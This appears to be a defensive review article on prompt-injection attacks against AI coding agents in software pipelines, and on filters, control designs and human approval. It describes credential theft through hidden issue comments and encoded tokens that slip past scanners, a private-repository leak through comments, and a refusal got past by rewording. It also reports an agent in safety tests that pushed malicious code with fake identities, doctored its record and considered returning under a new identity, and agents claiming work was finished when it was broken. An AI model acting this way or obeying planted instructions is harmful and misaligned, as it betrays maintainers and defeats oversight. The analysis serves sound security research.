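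Attacks succeeded most often on these vague tasks. With GPT-4o mini and no defence, the fixed attack succeeded on 87.5% of action-open tasks, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more precise kinds. Filters did not solve this, as AutoDojo's attacks beat PIGuard in 54.2% of action-open cases but only 17.3% of fully specified ones. When an agent has to take its task from the text it reads, an attacker can write a malicious request as an ordinary task, which contains no suspicious command for a filter to detect.

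A triage agent's task is fairly precise, because only the label depends on the issue. A repair agent told to fix whatever an issue describes has an action-open task, because the team wants a stranger's bug report to influence the code.

Defences outside the model did much better on vague tasks in AutoDojo. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE each kept the attack success rate at or below 11% for every kind of task. Some of the AutoDojo researchers also worked on ROPE, which tracks where sensitive arguments come from. But Ma and colleagues explain that for many action-open tasks, Progent and DRIFT allowed the agent only to read. This restriction prevents an attacker from changing anything, but would also keep a repair agent from writing a fix.

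*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence meant to avoid this choice by testing why an agent proposes a call. The defence runs the agent again with a version of the outside text that keeps the information but weakens any commands. If the agent no longer proposes the call, the defence treats the call as the result of an injection. In the developers' own adaptive tests with Gemini 2.5, attacks succeeded 6.6% of the time, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% for the other defences. But the paper excludes tasks in which the user lets untrusted text fully determine the action, and its example is also a to-do list. A repair agent that works directly from a stranger's issue is close to this excluded case.

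### Harm within the rules

Even a precise policy can permit a bad edit. In the earlier example, the agent disabled the certificate check by using a permitted tool on a permitted file. CaMeL could record that an outsider's comment had influenced the edit, but legitimate bug reports also influence edits, so that record alone wouldn't identify the attack.

CaMeL is also not designed to stop attacks that only change what the agent writes, as Narisetty and colleagues point out. The manipulated review in GitInject, for example, involved no forbidden call, so a policy that protected every credential would still allow it.

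The labels on data can also be wrong. CaMeL's protection depends on the request to the privileged model coming from someone trustworthy. If a harness loads an outsider's CLAUDE.md as part of the maintainers' instructions, the outsider helps write the plan. Narisetty and colleagues found that none of the designs they surveyed specifies in enough detail how to assign these labels in practice.

Secrets can also leak through a plan's behaviour without passing through a forbidden call. For example, if a plan stops with an error when a secret begins with a certain letter, anyone who can see whether the plan finished learns something about the secret. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two indirect leaks of this kind in their own system, one of which used errors that the attacker triggered.

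### How much useful work is lost

Restricting an agent prevents some legitimate work, but published figures for how much differ widely. CaMeL's developers reported that an agent using it completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. He and colleagues measured a loss of about 20% and five times the tokens. In AutoDojo, CaMeL reduced the number of completed tasks more than any of the other nine defences on four of the five models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* nevertheless calls the loss "comparatively modest" and expects it to shrink as models get better at writing plans.

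Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of model. CaMeL's developers used o3, a strong reasoning model, whereas AutoDojo used mostly small ones. A model that plans without seeing the data must anticipate what the data might contain, and a weaker model is more likely to get this wrong.

The figures for Progent also differ. It reduced task completion by at most seven percentage points in AutoDojo, but by about 18 in the test by Narisetty and colleagues, where it also needed around 15 times as many model calls per task. Narisetty and colleagues measured task completion during attacks, while AutoDojo's figure comes from runs without attacks. They also used Qwen2.5-7B to write the policies, and a weak model may well forbid tools that the task needs.

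Filters do not necessarily disrupt an agent's work less than other defences. PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced the share of completed tasks by a quarter to a half on every model in AutoDojo, because they removed harmless text that the agent needed. A team that compares defences only by attack success could choose one that blocks attacks by preventing most of the agent's work.

None of these figures comes from a delivery pipeline. A labeller with one fixed action might work almost as well under CaMeL, but an agent that must read a failing test before deciding what to do next might be unable to work from a plan fixed in advance.

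### What a pipeline test would need

The adaptive studies used simulated tools, prepared conversations or a chat interface. GitInject ran on live workflows and found successful attacks that simulators had missed, but its attacks did not adapt. A better study would test defences against an adaptive attacker using real runners, tokens, caches and release jobs in the researchers' own repositories.

Researchers would also need to share their attack programs. Kurakin and colleagues found that most adaptive attack programs are not public, because their developers fear misuse. The only reproducible open-source one they found was the tool that succeeded in two of 80 scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks from their competition that had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models. They gave the full set to British and American government institutes and offered to run evaluations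 for others on request. Restricting access keeps dangerous material from attackers, but it also means ordinary maintainers can test their workflows only with the weaker attacks.

These tests also give attackers too little time, even when they allow many attempts. In the competition and the swarm tests, each attack relied on one planted text and had to succeed in the agent's next turn. A pipeline attacker can spread an attack over weeks. At Cline, the signs of tampering appeared more than two weeks before the unauthorised release. A test that ends after the agent's first answer would count a harmless-looking first step as a failed attack.

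A team also needs a rule, set in advance, for when to stop testing a defence. A rule to stop once attackers find nothing new would not have ended the test in the competition, because successful attacks on every model continued to accumulate at a roughly steady rate. Deep and colleagues warn that testing for fewer than 50 to 100 rounds can make a defence look much better than it is, and two of their own defences failed only after round 240.

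Failed attacks also don't show how often a stronger attacker would succeed. Gemini 4 Argon resisted two weaker attackers in all 100 scenarios. Counting each attacker's first 150 attempts per scenario, that is about 30,000 failures. If these had been independent trials of equal difficulty, they would have ruled out, with 95% confidence, a success rate above about 0.01% per attempt for attackers like those two. When Argon then attacked itself, it broke 13 scenarios in at most 15,000 attempts, a success rate of at least about 0.09%.

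Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can never prove a defence robust, only show that a serious attempt to break it failed. A team could still use such a result if it recorded the attacking model, the budget and the attacker's knowledge, and repeated the test whenever a stronger attacking model came out. Dziemian and colleagues intend to update their competition every quarter for a similar reason. The right budget for testing a workflow that can publish a package remains a matter of judgement.

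The question is easier to answer for a control with only a few possible outputs, such as the script described earlier that accepts only labels from a fixed list. A tester can try every label and check that the script rejects other answers, and that result still holds if the attacker uses a stronger model.

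## What current pipeline security tools cover and miss

Many pipelines already have controls written in ordinary code, which an attacker can't persuade to ignore their rules. A well-run project scans its workflow files and dependencies, searches changes for leaked credentials, confines its runners and limits its tokens. Teams adopted these controls for scripts, which run only the commands somebody wrote into them. An agent chooses its own commands, and this undermines a different assumption behind each control:

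| Control | What it checks or limits | What it assumes | How an agent breaks the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow scanner | Workflow files, before they run | The file shows what the job will do | It picks its actions during the run, after reading text that isn't in the file |
| Dependency or advisory scanner | Component versions, against published vulnerabilities | Someone has published the flaw and linked it to a version | The fault may be unpublished, or may lie in the team's own settings |
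| Secret scanner | Text that looks like a known kind of credential | A leaked key keeps its recognisable form | It can rewrite the key before sending it |
| Runner sandbox and network rules | The files, processes and sites a job can reach | An approved destination means legitimate traffic | It can leak data through GitHub, which it needs for its work |
| Token permissions | What a credential can read or change | Whoever uses the credential is acting for its owner | It can use the credential to carry out a stranger's request |

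### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan published *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, which describes an attack that tests most of these controls. The attack stole credentials through three agents that work with GitHub Actions. The attacker puts instructions in a pull request or issue, and the agent returns the credentials through GitHub as well. The name plays on "command and control" servers, which attackers use to direct infected machines and which this attack does not need.

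The first target was Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic action that looks for flaws in pull requests. The action copied the pull request's title into Claude's prompt, didn't limit Claude's tools and gave Claude all of the job's environment variables. A malicious title got Claude to run commands that exposed the model key and the workflow token. Claude reported the output as a security finding, and the action posted it as a comment. The credentials also appeared in the workflow log, where an attacker could collect them without leaving anything in the pull request's conversation.

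Guan then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to try the same approach on other agents. Google's Gemini CLI Action read an issue and its comments, then publicly posted its own model API key.

Guan acknowledges that outsiders can use the Claude attack only where a project has relaxed GitHub's limits on forks' access to secrets, for example by using `pull_request_target`.

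A workflow scanner could flag that trigger but might miss the injection. The action's own code inserted the title into the prompt, so the project's workflow file did not have to mention the title. TaintAWI and similar scanners might therefore find no path to report.

GitHub's *Security Architecture* names three scanners that read workflow files. Actionlint looks for mistakes, zizmor for vulnerabilities such as ways to gain extra privileges, and poutine for supply-chain risks such as unsafe third-party actions. The document explains that checks made before a workflow runs limit which components it can load and how they connect, but not what happens during the run.

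### Why Copilot's credentials still left

Guan's third target, GitHub's Copilot coding agent, had more protection. It takes an issue assigned to it, works on the code and opens a pull request. The attacker put instructions in an HTML comment in the issue, which GitHub doesn't display but the agent still receives. The person who assigned the issue saw only a harmless request for help with debugging. A rule that only trusted people may start the agent would not have helped, because a trusted person started it.

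GitHub had added three protections around the agent, on top of the model's training and prompt. Each did what GitHub had built it to do:

1. The environment filter removed sensitive variables from the shell that ran the agent's commands. The agent's main program and a helper process that connected it to its tools kept their full environments, however, and a command in the shell could read them.
2. The secret scanner checked the agent's changes before they left the runner. It looked for patterns such as the letters at the start of GitHub's tokens. The agent had followed the attacker's instruction to encode the stolen text first, so no pattern matched.
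3. The firewall allowed connections only to approved sites. GitHub was one of them, because the agent has to send its finished work there, and the encoded credentials went out as a file in an ordinary pull request.

The attacker could then download and decode the 158 KB file. It contained four credentials, including the workflow token and a personal access token, which carries permissions that a user has granted.

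Encoding easily defeats a pattern search. Some GitHub tokens begin with "ghs_". If an agent moves every letter one place along the alphabet, the token begins with "hit_", and a scanner looking for "ghs_" finds nothing. Anyone who knows the rule can recover the original token. Guan's attack used a standard encoding, which a better scanner could decode before searching, but an attacker could then choose a less common one.

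The firewall is also hard to improve, because a rule based on the site's name can't distinguish a useful pull request from one that carries stolen data. The most dependable fix is therefore to keep the credentials where no command from the agent can read them, which makes the choice of encoding irrelevant.

GitHub closed Guan's report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. It reopened the report after he showed from Copilot's code that GitHub had meant the filter to prevent this exposure. GitHub then called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation", said it was looking for ways to restrict it further and paid him $500.

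GitHub already knew of the general danger. Its *Under the hood* (2026), published five weeks before Guan's report, warns that an agent with a shell can search process information and logs for credentials, then encode them in issues, comments or pull requests. GitHub included the warning to explain the design of a different product, Agentic Workflows.

### Flaws without a CVE entry

An advisory scanner checks the version of each component in a project against a database of published vulnerabilities and warns about any match. Many entries carry a CVE number, an identifier from the public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. According to *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026), none of the three vendors assigned a CVE number or published an advisory for the flaws Guan reported. Scanners that rely on those records therefore could not detect the flaws, and a clean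 result did not mean that a project was free of them.

Pinning an action to one exact version is good practice, but it can make this worse. A team that does so doesn't receive fixes automatically, and often learns from an advisory that it needs to update the pinned version. Guan told Lyons he knew for certain that some users had pinned a vulnerable version.

An advisory could also have made users feel safer than they were. Anthropic rated the Claude flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity, and its fix blocked the command that Guan had used to list the credentials, but Guan points out that another common command can read the same information. If an advisory had marked the new version as fixed, scanners would have stopped warning about an action that Anthropic says "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection".

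A vulnerability database works best for faults in particular versions of some code. Many agent faults arise because a team has combined a public trigger, a powerful token and a way to publish text. Each component may be working as documented, so no version number identifies the fault. A workflow scanner is better suited to finding such a combination, if its rules describe it and the workflow file shows every component.

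### How Agentic Workflows confine an agent

GitHub designed Agentic Workflows on the assumption that an agent will try to read and change things it should not, and will misuse the channels it has been given. Its documents describe protections at each stage of a run:

1. When a maintainer compiles a workflow, the compiler pins each action to an exact commit. In strict mode it rejects write permissions for the agent and wildcard entries in the list of approved sites. The maintainer can also run actionlint, zizmor and poutine at this point.
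2. When an event occurs, the workflow checks the role of whoever caused it. According to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, workflows triggered by pull requests ignore forks by default.
3. The workflow cleans the outsider's text. It rewrites HTML tags, removes links to unapproved sites and cuts off anything beyond half a megabyte or 65,000 lines.
4. The agent runs in a container, an isolated environment on the runner, behind a firewall. The model key stays in a separate container, where a proxy adds it to the agent's requests. Another container holds the credential for reading from GitHub.
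5. The agent can propose changes but can't make them. The system stores each proposal until the agent has finished.
6. A second agent examines the proposals for leaked secrets and malicious code. If it objects, the workflow stops.
7. Filters in ordinary code enforce the maintainers' limits on the kind and number of changes, such as no more than three pull requests per run. Separate jobs with narrow write permissions then carry out the approved ones.

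The fourth step addresses the weakness in Copilot by keeping the model key in a different container from the agent, which needs to use the key but not hold it. A command in the agent's container can then list every process it can reach without finding the key.

An attacker who controls the agent may still be able to use the key through the proxy. GitHub warns that the proxy does not separately authenticate code running in the agent's container, so malicious code there could presumably send its own requests to the model at the owner's expense.

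Many coding agents fail in a fully closed container because they need compilers and other programs from the runner, so GitHub also offers a more permissive mode. This mode gives the agent read-only access to selected system folders and lets it write to the user's home folder and the temporary folder. In the Codex exploit chain, researchers escaped a sandbox through debugging channels in the temporary folder, so this mode should be tested for similar escapes.

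The second agent is the least dependable part, because its verdict is a model's judgement. By default it uses the same AI engine as the workflow, and it examines the workflow's original prompt, so an outsider's text may reach it too. Teams can add conventional scanners at this step, including TruffleHog, which searches for secrets, and Semgrep, which looks for suspicious patterns in code.

GitHub acknowledges other limits. Isolation depends on the firewall, the container software and the runner's operating system. The design does not cover covert channels, which are hidden ways of passing information, or protect a workflow whose author has given a component the wrong permissions. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), which sets the rules for proposed changes, was still a working draft on 1 October, four weeks before the product became generally available.

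Teams that run an agent through an ordinary action do not get these protections. *Under the hood* explains that everything in an ordinary Actions job has the same level of trust by default, so a hijacked agent can reach credentials and contact any site. GitHub's 2026 changes to triggers, checkouts and the cache closed some routes into privileged jobs, but did not put a firewall around an agent already running in one.

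### GitLost

On 6 July 2026, while Agentic Workflows was in public preview, the security company Noma published an attack that extracted private data from it. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started when somebody assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body and could post only a comment in reply. It could also read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones.

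Noma's researchers wrote an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. After an automated rule assigned the issue, the agent fetched the README files from one public and one private repository and posted both in a public comment. Levi reports that the attack also worked with other triggers.

The model refused to do this at first, but Levi tried many variations and found that adding one linking word made it answer the request. He does not give the number of attempts or a success rate, so his report shows only that the attack is possible. The repositories in his evidence belong to a Noma account. In *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*, Cross (2026) found no confirmed use of the attack against a real organisation by September.

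Most of the product's safeguards did not apply to this leak. The agent only needed to read the private repository, so read-only access did not prevent the leak. The leaked content included no password or key that a secret scanner could recognise. There was no unusual traffic for the firewall to block, and the workflow's author had approved comments as an output. Cleaning the issue's text would not have helped, because it contained a polite request in plain English.

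The remaining safeguard was the second agent's check. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, this check runs automatically when a workflow uses approved outputs and looks for prompt injection, among other things. Levi writes that GitHub's guardrails failed but does not say whether this check ran or what it found.

The attack was possible only because of the token. According to GitHub's FAQ, a workflow can read other repositories only if its author supplies a personal access token that covers them. An author who followed the principle of least privilege, giving each component only the access it needs, would not have supplied one to a workflow that answers strangers in public. But the author may have wanted the agent to look up information across the company's projects, and permission to read a private file does not limit where the agent can repeat its contents.

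Ordinary code could block the leak described in The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* by recording that a run has read a private repository and then blocking any public comment from that run. This rule would work whatever the issue contained, though it would also block harmless comments that drew on private files. The article reports Noma's claim that the flaw can't be fixed in code, which is fair if it means that nobody can program a model to refuse every malicious request, but too strong as a claim about the leak.

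GitHub had already announced something similar. In March it promised controls "in the coming months" that would depend on whether a repository was public or private and on the role of the content's author. When it announced the public preview in June, GitHub (2026) said that agents' access to content now followed "integrity filter rules". Noma published its attack a month later, so either those rules did not cover this kind of leak or the tested workflow did not apply them.

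The news site Forkast reports that GitHub issued no CVE number, advisory or public statement about GitLost, but updated its documentation to describe the risky configuration. The missing CVE is weak evidence for Forkast's conclusion that the underlying problem remains, because if the fault lay in a customer's choice of token, there would be no product flaw for a CVE to identify. However, advisory scanners can't warn existing users about a note in the documentation, so users have to find and read it themselves.

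### What a tool can check automatically

OWASP's list of the ten main risks of AI agents includes "Agent Goal Hijack", in which an attacker redirects what an agent is trying to do. Forkast places GitLost under this entry. The entry describes the problem well, but a scanner can't detect a hijacked goal in a file, because the goal changes only when the agent reads the attacker's text.

Specific advice is easier to check. Guan recommends listing the tools, secrets and network destinations that an agent may use and blocking everything else. GitHub's documents give similar advice. A program can verify part of each measure:

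| Recommended measure | What a program can check | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Allow only listed tools | Whether the workflow has a list | Whether a listed tool can do more than its name suggests |
| Keep secrets from the agent | Whether the workflow passes a secret to the agent's job | Whether another process on the runner exposes one |
| Allow only approved sites | Whether the list contains wildcards | Whether an approved site can carry stolen data |
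| Keep forks from starting the agent | The trigger and its fork settings | Whether a trusted person will start it on a stranger's text |
| Give tokens the least access | Permissions written in the workflow file | Whether the task needs them, and what a stored token can reach |

The last row would matter most for GitLost. A workflow file contains the name of a stored token but not the repositories that token can access, because the token's owner sets those elsewhere. A scanner could still warn about any workflow that strangers can influence, that uses a personal access token, and that can publish text. Some warnings would be false alarms, but a maintainer could resolve each one by looking up what the token can access.

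### What researchers have studied

Research on language models in security has paid little attention to this part of the pipeline. Chitraju and Pritom (2026), in *LLMs in DevSecOps*, searched for studies from 2024 to mid-2026 that used a large language model for a security task, and sorted the 21 they selected by stage:

| Stage | Studies |
|---|---|
| Plan | 3 |
| Code | 4 |
| Test | 5 |
| Review | 3 |
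| Deploy | 2 |
| Monitor | 4 |

Dependency and provenance checks, secrets management, and wider supply-chain analysis are reported to be largely absent. Comment and Control did its damage in these areas.

The two deployment studies focus more on running pipelines than on defending them. The LogSage paper describes a tool that diagnoses failed pipeline runs. It reports an evaluation on about 1.07 million runs at the technology company ByteDance, in which more than 98% of the causes the tool identified were correct. The other study explores using a group of agents to optimise a pipeline. Neither study shows that a model can protect a release from an attacker.

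The study counts are too small to rank the stages with much confidence. Coding has only one more study than review, although Chitraju and Pritom write that coding and testing received "substantially greater attention" than deployment and review. Moving two studies to different stages would change the order.

The mapping also covers models that do security work, but generally not attacks on agents that work in pipelines. It is therefore evidence of a shortage of new defensive tools built on language models, but it doesn't show whether research on those attacks is also scarce.

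*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reviews 142 studies on the security of AI-assisted development. Most of the defences it covers rely on a model's judgement and address one threat at a time. The review lists enforceable limits on an agent's authority among the open research challenges. Copilot's three protections did not rely on a model's judgement, but each addressed a separate part of the problem, and the attack exploited a gap between them.

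### Known practice or new tools

Guan suggests that teams treat an agent like a new employee and ask which tools and secrets the role requires. An agent that sorts bug reports should not receive production credentials if an intern doing the same job would not. This supports the view that established practice would stop most of these attacks if properly applied.

His own cases and GitLost largely support this. In the Claude attack, GitHub's default rule for forks would have kept the credentials from an outsider's pull request. An agent limited to reading an issue and choosing labels could not have searched its runner for a Gemini key. In GitLost, the workflow's author could have withheld the token for private repositories.

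The Copilot case is different because the maintainers did not control the faulty component, a runtime built by GitHub. It left credentials where the agent could reach them, and no setting in a project's workflow file would have moved them out of reach. A maintainer could have checked the issue's raw text for hidden content before assigning it, but security would then depend on someone doing this every time.

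Fisher (2026) argues that new tools are needed because no standard way exists to run agents safely in CI. He writes that GitHub's Agentic Workflows is the only way he would feel safe using language models in GitHub Actions. GitLost is a reason to be less confident in that product, because an agent can publish what it was allowed to read even when its isolation holds.

Guan also argues that an agent's need for secrets directly conflicts with its need to read untrusted text. Agentic Workflows shows that the conflict is narrower than he suggests. It combines established techniques (separate containers, proxies and restricted tokens) to let an agent use a model key without being able to read it. But these techniques can't detect whether the agent is using its legitimate access for the maintainers or for a stranger. Existing permission systems can't express that distinction well, so new tools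 are most needed here, particularly ones that track data as CaMeL does.

For most of the other attacks, the harder problem is getting maintainers to adopt existing protections. A maintainer has to know that a protection exists, move the workflow to it and keep the defaults. For example, the thousands of workflows that already use Anthropic's ordinary action don't get a separate container for the model key until somebody rebuilds them.

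## What human approval can and cannot check

Since permission systems can't tell whether an agent is acting for its maintainers or for a stranger, many teams leave that judgement to a person. The person may be deciding whether the agent can start, whether it can take one particular action, or whether the project accepts its finished change. Each approval stops different attacks:

| Approval | What a refusal stops | What can go wrong after approval | Cost in automation |
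|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the agent | Every attack that depends on that run | The agent reads hostile text with all its usual privileges | Every outsider's contribution waits for a maintainer |
| A single action | Harm that the person can recognise from the request | A routine command may set off something else | The agent stops at each request, so somebody has to be there to answer |
| The finished change | Bad code reaching the product | Anything the agent leaked or altered while working stays leaked or altered | The agent can work alone, but each change waits for a reader |

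Isbarov and colleagues left approved runs out of their tests because refusing a run blocks every attack they studied, while approving it makes those attacks possible again.

Approving an agent's actions one at a time suits a developer at the keyboard. A pipeline job usually runs with nobody present to approve actions, so most of the evidence about such approvals comes from agents on developers' own machines. A pipeline can approximate this kind of approval by storing an agent's proposed actions, as GitHub's Agentic Workflows does, and having a person approve them before they run.

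Accepting the finished change is ordinary code review, and some teams keep this step even when an agent also reviews the code. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* describes a set-up in which Claude's findings neither approve nor block a pull request, and a designated code owner still has to approve it. But this approval comes too late to stop an attacker from stealing a credential. The attacker probably got into Cline's release through a triage agent that proposed no code, so a reviewer would have had no change to reject.

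### The argument for a human in the loop

The argument that a human in the loop makes a pipeline safe is simple. No harmful step takes effect until a person approves it, and a person who recognises a step as harmful will refuse. For the person to recognise it, four things have to be true:

1. The person sees what the agent saw.
2. The person understands what the action will do.
3. The person has time to check.
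4. The person does not rely on the agent's own summary.

### Text that the approver never saw

Hidden text violates the first premise. In the Copilot attack described earlier, the person who assigned the issue never saw the comment containing the attacker's instructions. Invisible characters in a rules file have the same effect. A harness can remove hidden text before the agent reads it or show the raw text to the approver. Either measure reduces the difference between what the agent reads and what the approver sees.

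The text can also change after the approval. Suppose a maintainer starts an agent by putting a trusted label on an issue. Other people can still add or edit comments while the job is starting. CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* explains that Anthropic's action is meant to ignore any comment written or edited after the label. But Sood's *Claude Code Action Bug* reports that version 1.0.185 checked the approver's permission against one event and applied the time limit using another. Someone with GitHub's triage role, who can manage issues but not change code, could therefore insert text into a run that a maintainer had authorised. This attacker already has a role in the project, unlike the outsider in the threat model.

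In a related fix listed in its change history, *Claude Code Action* now gives the agent an issue's title as it stood at the trigger, not a later version. More generally, a harness can save all the text at the moment of approval and give the agent only that copy. This would guarantee that later edits don't reach the agent, but the approver could still misjudge the text, even if nothing in it is hidden, as was the case with the issue in GitLost.

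### The 0DIN demonstration

Even a person who has read every file may not know what a command will do. In June 2026, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, showed this in a demonstration for 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding security flaws in AI systems. The attack had five steps:

1. A developer asked Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running. The project's setup notes looked normal.
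2. Claude installed the requirements and tried to use the program, which stopped with an error. The error message named a setup command to run first.
3. Claude ran that command, as a developer would.
4. The command started a script that looked up a text record in DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses. The script then executed whatever the record contained.
5. The attacker controlled the record. Its contents connected the machine to her server and gave her a command line with the developer's permissions.

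The developer's screen showed only that setup had begun and that the environment was ready. If Claude Code had asked for approval, the developer would have seen the setup command, which was the documented fix for the error.

Hall and Engelbrecht write that the repository contained no malicious code. This is true of the final instructions, but it is a generous description of the script, which fetched text from a record on the internet and executed it. A careful reviewer could have objected to that line without knowing what the record contained, and a scanner could have a rule against it. But neither could have determined from the files what the script would do after approval, because the attacker could change the record at any time without touching the repository.

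0DIN recommends that agents show what a setup command will run, including the scripts it calls and anything those scripts fetch. This would help, but an attacker's server could return a harmless response for the preview and a harmful one when the command runs, so the harness would have to execute the exact copy it showed. Blocking connections to unapproved servers would have cut off the attacker's command line in this case, whatever the developer approved.

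Most approval requests contain much less information than 0DIN recommends. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most requests in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases the request contained too little information, often because it showed a command without its effect on the files. In 80 cases the user had set the agent to proceed without asking.

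### Twice the pull requests for each reviewer

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measures how much time reviewers have at one software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

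Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. The company's total volume grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
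| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests also grew. Together, the rounded figures imply that roughly nine times as many pull requests went without any human review. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three reviews a month, but approved about twice as many changes without commenting. Reviewers may read a change carefully and still approve it without comment, so silent approvals don't directly measure attention.

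Coarse measures of quality barely changed. He et al. describe the merge rate as essentially flat despite its small decline, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the 7 or 14 days after merging a change the company had labelled AI-written.

These results are evidence against a sudden rise in obvious breakage, but they are much weaker evidence about missed security flaws. A team reverts a change only after somebody notices a problem, and a backdoor may never be noticed. In the earlier example of the disabled certificate check, a user noticed after three weeks, when both follow-up windows had closed. Reverts per developer also rose about 1.4 times while all pull requests per developer rose about 1.8 times, so the number of reverts grew even though their share did not. He and colleagues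 acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability. The data also do not show that more flaws got through, because the automated reviewers may have caught flaws that people used to catch.

This was one company with unlimited AI budgets, and the evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI received no outside review or comment. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which calculated a rate for each project before combining them, found that the median project reviewed almost everything it merged. A few very active projects can dominate a pooled figure. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of five agents received more comments on average than human ones, although they merged faster. Comment counts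 may also overstate human review, since bots wrote about half of all review comments at the company He and colleagues studied.

### How often people say yes

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not prove that users are careless. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do refuse when they have something to evaluate.

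The same article gives better evidence from an experiment. Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Once per session, the organisers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic's automatic check, a model that classifies each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers refused six of the 116 it missed. A person reviewing the commands that the check missed would therefore add little if they behaved like these testers.

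The testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. Anthropic also published the results to justify making the automatic check the default. Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests wear people out but wants independent confirmation, and notes that the check still missed 11% of the commands. He doubts that any such check could stop a malicious package that a project's instructions tell the agent to fetch before running its tests, a scenario close to the 0DIN attack.

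Developers describe their own behavior more favorably. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 practitioners how they handle permission requests, allowing multiple answers. Of the respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

Developers who carefully review the code their agents write do not necessarily review the agents' actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code. Of these, 64 (61%) still often approved at least one kind of action without close review, which was not clearly different from the 67% of other developers who did so. Approval without close review was more common among developers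 who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents than among those who did not (70% against 43%). This may be because they used agents more, although the gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long they had used them.

Developers who inspected the changed lines were an exception, as they less often approved without scrutiny requests to change pipeline, deployment or production settings. The survey cannot show whether inspecting the changes made them more careful, but the result fits Anthropic's finding that users scrutinise plans more than single commands.

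### When the agent writes the summary

A reviewer short of time may read the agent's description instead of the change itself. One respondent to Wu and colleagues wanted the agent to "clearly explain what it changed before asking me to approve it". This helps when the agent is honest and correct, but 41% of respondents said they often encountered agents that claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. An attacker who controls the agent can also control the explanation, as in NVIDIA's test, where Codex left the delay out of its summary.

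A second opinion helps only if the attacker has not influenced it too. In NVIDIA's test, the second model's summary also hid the delay. A review that only appears to come from someone else can fool people in the same way.

### A maintainer who refused

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in August 2026 that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of its cybersecurity tests. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created false identities to get it accepted. One account claimed to have reviewed the code and found no malware, and another thanked it for the independent review, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*. The project's maintainer refused the code.

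Like the outsider in the threat model, the agent could reach the product only by persuading a person to merge its code. Requiring approval of the finished change worked despite pressure and a false summary. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also reports that the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless when challenged, and considered returning under a new identity.

The case shows that human review can stop an attack that automated checks might have passed. It can't show how often this happens, because malicious changes that maintainers accept and nobody discovers go unrecorded. The maintainer also had more information than a single line in a permission request: the code, the accounts' behaviour, and a public objection.

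### Asking less often

If people stop paying attention after dozens of requests, one remedy is to ask them only about actions they cannot undo. Anthropic's automatic check blocks actions it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and lets the rest proceed. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found in May that screening by risk was the only approach claimed to combine few interruptions with high security, but that no product had adopted it, though Anthropic's check seems close.

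Irreversible actions can be hard to recognise. Leaked data can't be recalled, yet the leak may look like an ordinary comment. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% of practitioners were more willing to grant read-only access, but reading a private repository made GitLost possible. Pipelines have an advantage because their maintainers can list some consequential actions in advance. Ordinary code can then hold every package release and every change to a workflow file for human approval, so no model has to judge the risk.

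Reducing the number of approval requests would not be enough without also improving the information in them. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers approved about five in six dangerous commands.

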